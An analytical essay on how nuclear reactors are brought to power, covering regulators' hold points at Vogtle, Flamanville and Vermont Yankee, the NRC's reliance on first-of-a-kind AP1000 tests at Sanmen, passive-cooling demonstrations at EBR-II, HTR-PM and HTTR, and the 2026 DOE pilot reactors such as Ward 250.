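The best argument for letting the licensee decide is that its staff and suppliers understand the plant and its test data better than any inspector can. They can also decide at any hour. Delay is expensive, and the money is wasted if the wait adds nothing to safety. A 1,100-megawatt plant held at 50 percent power for a day loses about 13,000 megawatt-hours, worth roughly 400,000 dollars at 30 dollars per megawatt-hour.

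The same figure is also the best argument against the arrangement, because the people who approve power increases work for companies that lose money while the plant waits. At Vogtle 3, the owner's chief executive was telling shareholders when the plant might reach full power while staff still had about ten tests to do. NRC inspectors reported no violations for those months, so nothing suggests that this pressure changed a decision. But inspectors check only a small sample of tests, so they could easily miss a committee accepting a doubtful result.

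Defenders of the American system reply that the NRC can add licence conditions where a particular risk calls for them, as it did at Vermont Yankee. Besides the dryer conditions, it required Entergy to show by test, within 168 hours of operation at the new full power, that losing one condensate pump would not cut off all the water to the reactor. The NRC had spent more than 11,000 hours reviewing the uprate and over 900 on an engineering inspection before Entergy raised the power, and it could tell where the main uncertainties were. Licence conditions work less well against faults that nobody expects, such as the forgotten shipping flanges at Vogtle.

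Regulators can review power increases without causing long delays. Vermont Yankee's two halts lasted 41 days in total, and the NRC took six of those days to respond after receiving Entergy's evaluations. At Flamanville, each of the two power releases came ten days after EDF first applied for it, but 315 days passed between the releases. These figures understate the regulators' influence, since both agencies followed the work as it went along and EDF had to prepare long files. Even so, the companies' tests, repairs and analysis took most of the time. A regulator with fewer qualified staff could be much slower.

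A regulatory hold point also provides less independent evidence than it might seem to, because neither ASNR, the French regulator, nor the NRC repeats the whole test program. ASNR relied on spot checks and EDF's own results when it decided on the 25 percent step and, later, the 80 percent step. The hold point gives the power to refuse to people who do not lose money when the plant waits. EDF knows in advance that it will have to explain every unresolved fault to them in writing, which probably makes it harder to put off dealing with an awkward one.

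A company may start to treat the regulator's agreement as proof that the plant is ready. The French rules reduce this risk by requiring EDF to complete its internal review and by letting an agreement lapse when something new turns up.

A hold point is only as strict as the criteria for releasing it, whoever makes that decision, and companies ask to change these criteria while tests are under way. In January 2026, after Flamanville 3 had reached full power, ASNR (2026) examined EDF's request to temporarily relax the limit on maximum water flow in the reactor's cooling loops, which staff measure at several power levels. EDF needed the regulator's authorization for this, just as Entergy needed the NRC's approval to relax its Level 1 criteria. A licensee that could both approve its test results and loosen the limits by itself would face no outside check when it failed a test.

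## Extra tests on the first plant of a new water-cooled design

At most new plants, testing mainly checks whether the builders followed the design. When the design itself is new, engineers also need evidence that its new features work, and they would rather not collect that evidence again at every later plant. The first AP1000s to start up were in China, at Sanmen and Haiyang. Staff there ran a set of special tests, and Southern Nuclear then persuaded the NRC that it did not need to repeat them at Vogtle.

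### Qualification tests, first-of-a-kind tests and prototypes

Design qualification tests show that a new safety feature works, ideally before the NRC authorizes construction. Engineers usually run them on test rigs, either as separate-effects tests of one process, such as steam condensing in a tank, or as integral tests of several connected systems. Westinghouse used both kinds for the AP600, the smaller design from which it developed the AP1000. One of the integral test rigs, at Oregon State University, is a quarter of the real plant's height and has electric heaters instead of fuel.

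A first-of-a-kind test covers a design feature that no operating plant has used before, such as the very large squib valves in some new designs. It takes place in the finished plant, as part of the initial test program. In its guide, the NRC asks applicants to identify these tests early in the licensing process rather than listing them itself.

A prototype plant is a full-size reactor that a company uses to test the design. It resembles the standard plant but may have extra safety equipment to protect staff and the public during the tests. The NRC may also restrict where the company builds it and how operators run it. No rule requires a company to build a prototype, and the owner of one may run it commercially. The option matters more for gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, which have less operating experience than water-cooled ones.

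Section 50.43(e) of the NRC's regulations requires either acceptable tests of a prototype or evidence that each new safety feature works, that the features work together, and that there are enough data to check the safety models. If test rigs and simulations cannot supply all of this evidence, the applicant may add tests on the real plant to its startup program.

Rigs cannot answer some questions because they cannot copy every process at the right scale. In a rig a quarter as tall as the plant, water driven by density differences moves about half as fast, so it covers the shorter distance in half the time. Engineers can correct for that, but small pipes and tanks also lose relatively more heat through their walls, and hot and cold water may mix differently in them.

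### The tests reserved for the first AP1000s

Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* limits some tests to the first plant and others to the first three. These tests measure physical behavior that should not change from one plant to the next.

| Test | Plants | Stage | What staff check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-up of the refueling water tank | First | Hot functional testing | How heat from the passive heat exchanger spreads through the tank |
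| Vibration inside the reactor vessel | First | Hot functional testing | Whether flowing water shakes the internal structures too hard |
| Surge line temperatures | First | Hot functional testing and first fuel cycle | How layers of hot and cooler water bend the pipe to the pressurizer |
| Heated core makeup tanks | First three | Hot functional testing | Whether the tanks circulate, then drain, when hot |
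| Depressurization blowdown | First three | Before fuel loading | How the valves that lower reactor pressure perform in a real discharge |
| Natural circulation through the steam generators | First | Low power | Whether the steam generators can cool the core without pumps |
| Natural circulation through the passive heat exchanger | First | After fuel loading | Whether it removes as much heat as predicted |
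| Control rod out of line with its bank | First | 30 to 50 percent power | Whether instruments detect it and power stays within limits |
| Load following | First | Between 100 and about 50 percent power | Whether the reactor can follow demand without boron changes |

One pipe connects the top of each core makeup tank to a coolant pipe, and another connects the bottom of the tank to the reactor vessel. When valves in the lower pipe open, cold borated water sinks into the reactor and hot water rises into the tank to replace it. If a leak has partly emptied the coolant pipes, steam enters the top of the tank instead, and the tank drains.

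Water at 530°F (277°C) is about a quarter less dense than cold water, while steam is far less dense still. For the same height, the driving force during circulation is therefore about a quarter of that during draining. Flow is proportional to the square root of the driving force, so with the same resistance, circulation would be about half as fast as draining.

Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment* describes how staff test both modes. They start with cold water in the tanks and a cooling circuit at 530°F or hotter, then open the valves. The coolant pumps stop after a short delay, and temporary instruments measure the flow from each tank.

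Westinghouse predicted this flow with NOTRUMP, its computer code for analyzing small pipe breaks. It ran the code with the highest and lowest expected pipe resistance to get the range in which the measured flow should fall. The temperatures were harder to predict because, in the real tank, hot water floats on cold water in a distinct layer, while the code divides the tank into cells and assumes the water in each mixes completely. Engineers used more cells to reduce the error. They also calculated how long it should take to replace about half of the water, and compared this with when the hot layer reached a sensor halfway down the tank.

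For the draining test, staff let the tank water heat to at least 350°F, close the tank valves and reheat the cooling circuit. They then stop the pumps, reopen the valves and open one of the paths that lower the reactor's pressure. As the reactor loses water, the tanks should switch from circulating to draining. Staff also check that the level instruments work in a hot tank, because in an accident the instrument readings determine when further pressure-relief valves open.

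At Sanmen 1, NOTRUMP overestimated how much water and steam would escape through the open path. Westinghouse adjusted its model of that path, and the new simulation agreed with the tests at both Sanmen 1 and Sanmen 2. The agreement with Sanmen 2 is better evidence because the model had been adjusted to fit the Sanmen 1 test. The draining test had no numerical limit based on NOTRUMP. The plants passed because the tanks drained and the instruments worked.

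These tests also cause some wear, because hot water suddenly enters cold, thick-walled equipment. The design allows for five such temperature cycles. Repeating the tests at every plant would use up some of those cycles to confirm what engineers may already know.

The **passive heat exchanger** is a bundle of C-shaped tubes inside the refueling water tank. The tubes give off less heat if hot water collects around them, so staff at Sanmen 1 placed temperature sensors at several heights and at several distances from the bundle.

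With the coolant pumps off and the tank at 80°F, the required heat removal is 52 megawatts when the reactor coolant is at 520°F and about 33 megawatts when it is at 420°F. The requirement falls by 38 percent, while the temperature difference between the coolant and the tank falls by 23 percent. This is partly because water flows through the tubes more slowly when the temperature difference is smaller.

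The tank is unlikely to be at exactly 80°F during the test, so engineers enter the actual conditions into LOFTRAN, the computer code used for part of the accident analysis, and calculate how much heat the exchanger should have removed. The exchanger passes if it removed at least that much. The test therefore checks both the equipment and whether the code's predictions are conservative.

After fuel loading, staff at the first plant test the exchanger again, using heat from the core. The NRC's manual for inspectors describes a low-power version of this test, done just after the natural circulation test of the steam generators. Staff manually start the flow through the exchanger, reduce the heat removed by the steam generators, and use the exchanger's flow and temperatures to calculate its share of the heat removal. The tank's average temperature must stay below 150°F.

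**Vibration.** The AP1000's pumps push water through the reactor vessel hard enough to shake the steel structures that hold and surround the fuel. Westinghouse predicted this movement, and staff at Sanmen 1 measured it with sensors. Each critical part had to vibrate at least a million times before the final inspection. A part that vibrates twice a second reaches a million in less than six days, and Westinghouse requires full coolant flow for 240 hours, or ten days. No measurement exceeded its limit, and the structures needed no changes.

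In its vibration guidance, the NRC calls the first set of these structures a "prototype", meaning only that later plants can use it as a reference. This label does not make Sanmen 1 a prototype plant under section 50.43(e).

### What the NRC accepted at Vogtle

The owner of a later AP1000 must either run the special tests or justify relying on earlier results. In January 2012, the NRC sent Southern Nuclear six topics to address if it wanted to rely on tests in China. The topics included quality assurance, instrument calibration and how closely the Chinese plants matched Vogtle.

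Southern Nuclear made its first request in August 2018, covering the tests of the refueling water tank, vibration and core makeup tanks. The NRC approved it in January 2019 in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 & 4* (2019). The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4 Issuance of Amendments* (2019), an approval released in October, covered the blowdown tests. Another approval with the same title, released in December, covered the four tests done after fuel loading.

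*Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019) describes how the NRC examined those four tests. From August to October 2019, NRC staff read procedures, results and calculations in Westinghouse's online document room and held two telephone meetings with the company's experts. Southern Nuclear employees had watched the tests from the control room at Sanmen 1 and had compared the completed records with the NRC's inspection procedures for AP1000 startup tests.

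For the control rod and load-following tests, NRC staff compared Sanmen's procedures with Vogtle's requirements section by section. In the load-following test, operators lower the power from 100 to about 50 percent over two hours, hold it there for two to ten hours and raise it again over two hours. During the hold, they also change the load by 2 percent a minute to imitate changes in grid frequency. The reactor has to follow these changes without any change in boron, and the distribution of power in the core has to stay within its limits, and Sanmen 1 met both criteria.

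The staff's questions were mostly about gaps in the records:

- They asked how Haiyang had handled instruments that were out of calibration. Southern Nuclear replied that the tests in its request had not relied on those instruments.
- Southern Nuclear had left the valves that start flow through the passive heat exchanger off its list of matching components. It said that both sites had bought these valves to the same specification.
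- One evaluation of the heat exchanger was labeled "preliminary". Southern Nuclear pointed the staff to the final calculation and to its own engineers' separate evaluation.

One neutron detector channel at Sanmen also responded unexpectedly when a control rod stopped moving. Westinghouse judged the response acceptable, and the NRC agreed. The audit ended with no open items. Rankin reports that, according to Southern Nuclear's review, the passive heat exchanger performed at least as well as the safety model predicted.

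Much of this evidence came from Westinghouse, which designed the plants, set the acceptance criteria, analyzed the results and judged whether design changes could affect them. Southern Nuclear's observers and engineers gave a second opinion, but their company also stood to gain from skipping the tests. The NRC's audit was the main outside check, and it relied on documents and conversations with the two companies.

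At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear did not have to repeat any of the four tests but still had to run the tests required at every AP1000. These included draining the cold core makeup tanks to measure pipe resistance. Southern Nuclear also planned to check the structures inside the reactor vessel for vibration damage, without the sensors used at Sanmen.

Southern Nuclear's September 2019 request to drop the passive heat exchanger's natural circulation test before fuel loading went further, because that test was meant for every AP1000. The company argued that the remaining tests still followed Regulatory Guide 1.68. In the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the staff disagreed, but they accepted the remaining tests, together with operating data, as an alternative to the guide. Vogtle had to show that:

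- the top of the exchanger is more than 26.3 feet above the center of the hot coolant pipe
- before flow starts, the water in the inlet pipe is hotter than 400°F and the water in the return pipe is cooler than 220°F
- the resistance of the whole path is no more than 3.085 × 10⁻⁶, in the units used for the emergency cooling lines
- the exchanger removes enough heat with the coolant pumps running at reduced speed.

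These checks are reassuring because, by a rough calculation, water would flow at about 900 gallons a minute even at the maximum resistance. Water at 400°F is about 10 percent lighter than water at 220°F. Over 26.3 feet, this difference drives the flow about as strongly as a column of water 2.6 feet high, and the formula h = R × Q² converts that height into a flow rate.

The formula is less reliable for the start of the flow, because friction is relatively higher when the water has just begun to move. The NRC considered the start separately and found that the exchanger's outlet valves provide most of the resistance at that moment. It concluded that natural circulation was very likely to start, so the licence no longer requires anyone at Vogtle to observe the start of circulation.

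### What carries over from one plant to the next

The argument for skipping a test at Vogtle has two steps. First, results from Sanmen show that a model correctly predicts how the equipment behaves for given heights, volumes and resistances. Second, measurements at Vogtle show that these values are within the permitted range there. If both steps are right, the model's prediction should also hold at Vogtle.

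The two plants therefore have to match only in the ways that affect the result. For the core makeup tanks, Southern Nuclear lists their size, shape and location, and the layout and resistance of their pipes. For the vibration test, it had to consider the electricity supply, because China's grid runs at 50 cycles per second and the American grid at 60. The difference did not matter, since electronic drives supply the coolant pumps at 60 cycles in both countries.

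Operating procedures sometimes have to match too. In the surge line, hot water can flow above cooler water, and the uneven expansion strains the pipe. How often and how strongly this happens depends partly on how operators heat and cool the plant. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for the surge line therefore relies on Southern Nuclear's confirmation that Vogtle would use the same heating and cooling procedures as Sanmen 1.

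The quality of construction at the first plant also matters. In a 2012 letter, the NRC asked about quality assurance during construction in China. Southern Nuclear replied that it did not need to validate this, because the tests examine how the design behaves and Westinghouse's control of the design keeps the plants standard. This argument is weak on its own, because if builders at Sanmen had accidentally installed pipes with less resistance than the design called for, the tanks could have passed a test that a correctly built plant would fail. The Chinese plants also had to meet the same criteria for pipe resistance and tank volume as Vogtle, which is a better answer because those checks measure what the builders installed.

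A good result at Sanmen could not have revealed construction errors at Vogtle, such as the forgotten shipping flanges. Vogtle's own checks can find such errors only if the errors affect something staff measure. For example, a partly blocked pipe from a core makeup tank would show up as high flow resistance when the tank drains.

Trapped gas is harder to rule out. A pocket of gas at the top of the passive heat exchanger's loop could stop a flow driven by gravity, but during a test the coolant pumps might push the gas through. The AP1000 has an instrument that detects gas at the high point, and Vogtle's staff had to test that instrument and check the slope of the inlet pipe. But separate checks like these don't cover problems that nobody has anticipated, and a full natural circulation test at Vogtle might have caught one.

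Testing three plants instead of one does little to solve this problem. If one AP1000 in five had a construction error that made it fail the test, three plants would still all pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The three tests are more useful as measurements. Southern Nuclear reports that the core makeup tanks performed much the same at Sanmen 1 and 2 and that Haiyang 1 gave similar results. This suggests that ordinary differences in construction have little effect on how the tanks circulate water.

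The results also apply only to the parts of the plant that the tests covered. Southern Nuclear referred to the reactor's cooling circuit and steam generators when it argued that Vogtle matched Sanmen 1 for natural circulation. Even the load-following test, which involves the turbine, had acceptance criteria only for the core and its boron. Success at Sanmen was therefore weak evidence about Vogtle's turbine, generator and feedwater systems. All four of Vogtle 3's startup trips with a reported cause began in those systems.

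Westinghouse has since made Vogtle 4 the standard reference plant for new AP1000s, according to Power Magazine. Future owners can copy a plant that has already been built and run. But the NRC excused both new Vogtle units from the special tests, so future owners who want to skip those tests will still need the results from Sanmen and Haiyang.

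## Starting up gas-cooled, sodium-cooled and very small reactors

Southern Nuclear could rely on test results from Sanmen because its plant has the same design. Companies that want to build reactors cooled by helium or liquid sodium have far fewer plants to learn from, and Regulatory Guide 1.68 covers only water-cooled reactors. The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Content of Application Project* (2024) gives these companies interim guidance on testing. The NRC does not expect them to follow the list of tests in Regulatory Guide 1.68, but says the guide may offer useful insights.

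### What carries over from water-cooled plants

The NRC keeps the sequence of stages, from tests without fuel to the rise to full power. The licensee still sets acceptance criteria in advance, plans hold points for its own reviews and retests whatever it modifies. Plant safety must never depend entirely on untested or temporary equipment.

The interim guidance drops most of the numbers, including the power levels for hold points, the minimum count rate for startup and the limit on the reactor period. Each applicant uses its own safety and risk analysis to determine which equipment controls reactivity, removes heat and contains radioactive material, and how to test it. This suits designs that have little in common, but NRC reviewers have no standard list to compare an application with.

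Staff approach criticality in much the same way in any reactor, with neutron counts and an inverse multiplication plot. Many other steps change with the coolant:

| Pressurized-water reactor | Helium-cooled reactor | Sodium-cooled reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Operators dilute boron to reach criticality | They add fuel or withdraw rods | They add fuel or withdraw rods |
| Pumps heat the water before fuel loading | Blowers heat the helium, and staff dry the graphite in the core | Heaters keep the sodium above its melting point of 98°C |
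| Staff check the margin to a film of steam on the fuel | Helium cannot boil, so staff check fuel temperatures | Sodium boils at about 880°C, far above normal operation |
| Tanks and pumps add water in an accident | Heat can leave through the vessel wall | Sodium can carry heat to air coolers by natural circulation |

Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so a leak like the one at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995 can start a fire. In many helium-cooled designs, the main barrier against a radioactive release is the fuel itself, which consists of TRISO particles, tiny kernels of uranium inside layers of carbon and ceramic that hold in the fission products. Staff cannot pressure-test millions of particles for leaks as they would a steel containment, so they have to rely on samples tested beforehand and on measurements of radioactivity in the helium as power rises.

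The manufacturer of a very small reactor may want to finish most of the tests in its factory before shipping the reactor to the customer. The NRC accepts factory measurements if later handling and installation do not change what was measured. The company that will run the reactor remains responsible for showing that all the required checks are complete.

The NRC also wants the startup program to cover inherent and passive safety features, which rely on physical effects such as thermal expansion and natural circulation instead of powered equipment. At a few sodium-cooled and helium-cooled reactors, staff have tested these features by deliberately shutting off the cooling.

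### Stopping the coolant at EBR-II

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat. On 3 April 1986, staff from Argonne National Laboratory twice removed its normal cooling at full power, with the usual automatic responses blocked or bypassed. They first switched off the coolant pumps, and later that day they stopped the second sodium circuit, which carries heat to the steam generators. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports that the chain reaction died down both times without a trip.

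The reactor had been running since the 1960s, so these were not startup tests. But they show how engineers can work up to a test that would be reckless to run first.

The power fell because hot sodium makes the core expand, and more neutrons then escape. Let P be the power and F the coolant flow, each as a share of its full value. The sodium warms up in proportion to P/F as it passes through the core. Going from zero to full power lowered EBR-II's reactivity by 0.30 dollars, where one dollar equals the delayed neutron fraction. At least 85 percent of this effect (0.255 dollars) depended on P/F, and the rest (0.045 dollars) on power alone. If the sodium entering the core stays at the same temperature, these effects balance when:

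0.255 × (P/F − 1) = 0.045 × (1 − P)

With P close to zero, P/F is about 1.18, so sodium that normally warms by 100°C in the core now warms by 118°C. If the effect were split evenly between P/F and power, P/F would be 2 and the sodium would warm by 200°C. Uranium oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs hotter, so more of the effect depends on power. Planchon and colleagues therefore expect a much less favorable response from reactors that use it.

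This balance applies at the end of the test. Temperatures peak earlier because the flow at first falls faster than the power, so the peak depends on how long the pumps take to stop.

Staff ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, including these:

| Test | Starting power | Time for the pumps to stop | Predicted peak temperature of the fuel cladding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 to 32 | 16.7 percent | 19 to 85 seconds | 613 to 679°C |
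| 39 | 100 percent | 300 seconds | 672°C |
| 40 | 50 percent | 95 seconds | 635°C |
| 43 | 70 percent | 95 seconds | 713°C |
| 44 | 90 percent | 95 seconds | 774°C |
| 45 | 100 percent | 95 seconds | 802°C |

Tests 27 to 32 took place in May 1985. Chang, Mohr and Planchon explain in *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* that staff kept the power low, at a sixth of full power, so that the uranium fuel and its steel cladding would stay well below the temperature at which they melt together. The flow was also low, at 19 percent, so P/F was 0.88 and the sodium warmed almost as much as at full power. Staff could therefore rehearse at realistic temperatures.

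After each test, engineers compared the measured temperatures with the predicted ones and had to understand any difference before the next test. They also repeated some basic measurements shortly before the final tests. For example, they changed the coolant flow slightly and checked that the power responded as their computer model predicted.

The predicted temperatures for tests 44 and 45 exceeded 715°C, the usual cladding limit for such events. Engineers first heated fuel samples in a furnace to find out how long the cladding could survive at higher temperatures. Then they ran a fuel assembly at high temperature in EBR-II until its cladding failed, releasing only some gas. The cladding lasted longer than the furnace results had suggested, so they set a higher limit that took into account time as well as temperature.

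For the loss-of-flow tests, EBR-II staff bypassed the trips that would normally have shut the reactor down when the flow dropped, and replaced them with a trip on high sodium temperature. They also cut the power to the motors that move the control rods, because a rod moving out during the test could have overheated the fuel. The rods could still drop in a trip. The team had calculated what would happen if a serious fault occurred at the worst moment of each test. Operators at Chernobyl also disabled protection systems for a test 23 days later, but nobody had analyzed the state their reactor was in.

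In the full-power loss-of-flow test, core temperatures peaked after about a minute and a half and then fell. Planchon and colleagues graph the measurements and report good agreement with the predicted sodium temperatures near the top of the core. The 802°C figure was calculated for the cladding of the hottest fuel pin, with allowances for uncertainty, and no sensor measured the corresponding temperature. The researchers found no damage to the core or the plant.

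The loss of the second circuit was a much milder test. The sodium entering the core slowly became hotter, and each degree Fahrenheit lowered reactivity by 0.004 dollars. Shutting down from full power adds 0.30 dollars, so a 75°F (42°C) rise was enough to offset it. The sodium at the top of the core cooled. Engineers had predicted this, so they ran the test only at 50 and 100 percent power.

The results depend on the pumps slowing gradually. Staff had upgraded the pump controls so that energy stored in spinning machinery kept the pumps turning for about 95 seconds. If both pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the temperature trip would have had to shut the reactor down. The tests also did not cover a control rod moving out by mistake, because staff had switched off the rod motors to prevent it.

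Planchon and colleagues argue that the tests answer the old objection that nobody could demonstrate inherent safety without risking serious damage. They also found that the reactor's response to small disturbances reliably predicted its response to losing its cooling, so a new plant of a similar type could begin its tests with small disturbances.

### Switching off the power at HTR-PM

HTR-PM is a power plant in Shandong, China, with two helium-cooled reactor modules that share one turbine. The fuel is TRISO particles inside graphite balls, which pass slowly through the core. In 2023 a team from Tsinghua University tested each module by cutting off its cooling.

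Each test began at 200 megawatts of heat, 80 percent of the module's 250-megawatt design power. According to GRS, a German nuclear safety research organization, staff switched off the power supply completely, which stopped the helium blowers and the pumps that feed water to the steam generator. For a module that had run for a year at 200 megawatts, the Way–Wigner formula gives about 2 megawatts of decay heat an hour after shutdown. This heat had to spread through the graphite and out through the vessel wall.

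The American Nuclear Society's *Chinese pebble-bed reactor passes “meltdown” test* reports that both modules cooled down without active intervention. In POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the Tsinghua researchers describe this as the first such demonstration in a commercial-scale high-temperature reactor.

A larger core has less surface through which to lose each megawatt of heat. An HTR-PM module compensates by being tall and narrow and by making only about a thirtieth as much heat per cubic meter as a pressurized-water core. Testing both modules gave some evidence that the result did not depend on how one particular module was built. A broken pipe that let the helium escape would be a harder test than a power failure, because after a power failure the helium stays under pressure in the vessel and still carries some heat away from the fuel.

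Engineers in Japan approached full power more slowly. At the HTTR, a helium-cooled research reactor, they stopped all the gas circulators at 30 percent power in 2010 and at full power (30 megawatts) in March 2024. JAEA's *Results of safety demonstration tests* shows that power fell almost to zero in the second test without the shutdown system operating.

### Three criticalities by 4 July 2026

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has recently taken a different approach, with much smaller reactors and a deadline. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which set a goal of at least three test reactors reaching criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. DOE selected 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

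| Reactor | Company | Site | Criticality in 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | TRISO fuel, with sodium heat pipes |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June | Helium-cooled, TRISO fuel |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Water-moderated test core |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Sodium-cooled |
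| Groves | Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | Announced by 6 August | Low-power reactor for isotope work |

Patel counts Unity as the third reactor (*Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*, 2026) and Aalo's as the fourth (*Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*, 2026). Deployable Energy entered through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, a successor program that DOE set up in March 2026. Without Unity, DOE would still have met the target, but only on the last day, because Aalo's reactor went critical in the early hours of 4 July.

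DOE had intended the pilot program for sites outside the national laboratories, but of the reactors that met the deadline, only Ward 250 was at such a site.

DOE authorizes these reactors itself, so they do not need an NRC licence for testing. The company and DOE first sign a nuclear safety design agreement, which sets out the design requirements, the rules that apply and the method of safety analysis. The company then submits a preliminary safety analysis for construction and a final one for operation. In an operational readiness review before startup, reviewers check that the equipment, procedures and operators are ready.

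These steps can go quickly. DOE approved Ward 250's preliminary analysis in February 2026 and its final one on 23 April, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. The reactor went critical 56 days later. ACRS slides show that Unity received preliminary approval on 22 May and final approval on 11 June. It went critical 19 days later.

### What zero-power criticality shows

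Unity's test produced less than one watt of heat, while the planned commercial version would supply one megawatt of electricity. At less than one watt, a core builds up almost no fission products and needs no cooling, which is a large part of why Unity's safety review could be short.

A zero-power test shows whether staff can start, sustain and stop a chain reaction in the core, and it lets engineers check their physics calculations. During such a test, the reactor is below its full operating temperature and no coolant actively removes heat, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026).

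A test that produces almost no heat cannot show whether hot fuel lowers reactivity as predicted, whether pipes have room to expand, whether the coolant reaches every part of the core or whether decay heat escapes after a shutdown. Mark-0, for example, has heat pipes, which are sealed tubes in which sodium boils at the hot end and condenses at the cool end. Its core produced almost no heat, so the pipes carried very little.

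After the Mark-0 test, the Department of Energy said the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The test supports only the much narrower claim that staff could safely start and control the core at zero power. The department's statement on Ward 250 two weeks later was more careful, describing criticality as a step that a reactor must achieve before it can generate power (Department of Energy, 2026).

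### Ward 250 from zero power to electricity

Valar took Ward 250 further than the other companies took their reactors. It first built a full-size prototype without nuclear fuel to test the heat and pressure systems. In November 2025 it tested the physics in a separate zero-power core called Nova, which Los Alamos National Laboratory operated in Nevada. In one week, staff brought the core to criticality in 10 configurations and ran 26 tests below criticality. Ward 250 then combined the chain reaction with the cooling and power equipment.

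Raising the reactor's power took days. *Race against the clock for US Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* (Molinelli, 2026) reports that it had reached 10 kilowatts of heat by 22 June, four days after criticality. The first major target was 100 kilowatts, and the reactor's peak power is 250 kilowatts. Valar Atomics' *Castle Country* describes "full power operations" days after criticality but does not give the power level.

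On 26 June, the company says, staff shut the reactor down, turned off all active cooling and simulated a complete loss of electricity. The reactor cooled safely. But Ward 250 had run for only eight days, and probably for four days at most at 100 kilowatts. By the Way–Wigner formula, a reactor run for four days at that power would produce less than 800 watts of decay heat an hour after shutdown, about as much as a toaster. The version Valar plans to develop would supply 5 megawatts of electricity, and after a year at full power it would have to shed more than 100 kilowatts of decay heat. The test was a sensible early step, but HTR-PM's tests started from at least 800 times as much power and are much stronger evidence for passive cooling in large reactors.

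On 1 July, Ward 250 generated electricity in front of an audience. Deseret News (2026) reports an electrical output of 100 kilowatts, but Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026) reports about 10. The lower figure is more plausible, because the target for heat output was 100 kilowatts and a reactor turns only part of its heat into electricity.

As of December 2026, the latest dated account of Ward 250's progress is Move the Needle, from 21 September. It describes a research reactor that has produced usable electricity but has not shown years of reliable operation. Public reports do not establish whether the reactor has run at its peak of 250 kilowatts. Valar still needs an NRC licence before it can sell power.

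The other reactors are at earlier stages. DOE expects the Mark-0 test to help later reactors produce electricity from 2027. Deployable Energy planned more physics tests of Unity in 2026, including tests of passive shutdown and decay heat removal, and aims to run full-power tests by July 2027. Aalo's test reactor is a stand-in for Aalo-X, a full-power demonstration reactor under construction on the same plot in Idaho. Oklo's Groves was designed to run at low power. A sixth project, Deep Fission's underground Gravity reactor, had completed only its safety design agreement by August.

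### Fast testing and its critics

One argument for fast, small tests is that these reactors have produced so few fission products that a company can learn from mistakes that would be very serious in a large plant. Another is that measurements reduce the need to argue over models. Valar's engineers had data from a real core before they finished Ward 250, much as engineers at EBR-II used low-power tests to check their predictions for later tests.

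Companies also learn to build and run reactors. Oklo says Groves gave its staff experience buying parts, writing startup procedures and training operators. According to DOE, Mark-0 was the first new privately developed reactor without water cooling to go critical in the United States in more than four decades, so few people had recent experience starting one.

The pace also has precedents. The Army's APPR-1, a small pressurized-water reactor in Virginia, first went critical in April 1957 and soon supplied electricity to the grid. It produced about 10 megawatts of heat, a hundred times Ward 250's first target.

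Move the Needle reports critics' worries that political deadlines and pressure on the NRC, which is supposed to be independent, could weaken scrutiny. The pilot program raises a further concern because DOE both approved the safety analyses and was responsible for meeting the president's target. At Vogtle, the company had a schedule to keep, but the NRC had no target date for criticality. None of the five startups led to a reported accident. This is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence that the reviews were good, because at such low power many errors in the cooling design would have had no visible effect.

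Small reactors can still be dangerous. In 1961 an operator at SL-1, another small Army reactor, lifted a control rod too far by hand, and the surge in power killed three people. SL-1 was meant to produce only about 3 megawatts of heat. A zero-power reactor can have the same kind of accident, so even a test below one watt needs a careful review of how much reactivity staff can add and how fast.

The deadline also affected what companies chose to test. A reactor counted toward the target as soon as it went critical, even at less than a watt, so adding cooling or running longer did not help a company meet it. Several companies tested a simplified core first, which is good practice if the harder tests follow. Valar set itself the stricter goal of producing power by 4 July.

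A fast power increase leaves less time for run-in failures to appear. A very small reactor has fewer systems to test than a large plant, but a blower bearing must run for just as many hours before an overheating problem becomes apparent. Ward 250 could not accumulate those hours in its first days at power.

How much this matters depends on how companies use the results. Under the rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, a company applying for a commercial licence can rely on DOE's authorization of a demonstration reactor. If that reactor's core has run only below one watt, the authorization rests on a safety analysis of a reactor with almost no heat to remove, so NRC reviewers would still need other evidence that the commercial version can cool its fuel.

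## What startup testing has found and what it has missed

Official investigations have documented startup programs in which staff found a fault in time, saw a sign of a fault but failed to act, or skipped the test that would have revealed it. They have also documented faults that no startup test could have found. The NRC has counted how often new reactors trip.

### How often new reactors trip

*1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* (Eisenhut, 1984) reports that 77 American plants had 499 unplanned trips in 1983, an average of 6.5 each. Plants in their first two years of commercial operation averaged 14.5. Without the few plants that had unusually many trips, nearly all of them very new, the overall average falls to 5.4.

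San Onofre 3 in California, which had not yet begun commercial operation, had the most trips, at 21. Its reactor was critical for only a fifth of the year, so it tripped about once every three and a half days of running, compared with about once every 37 days for the average plant.

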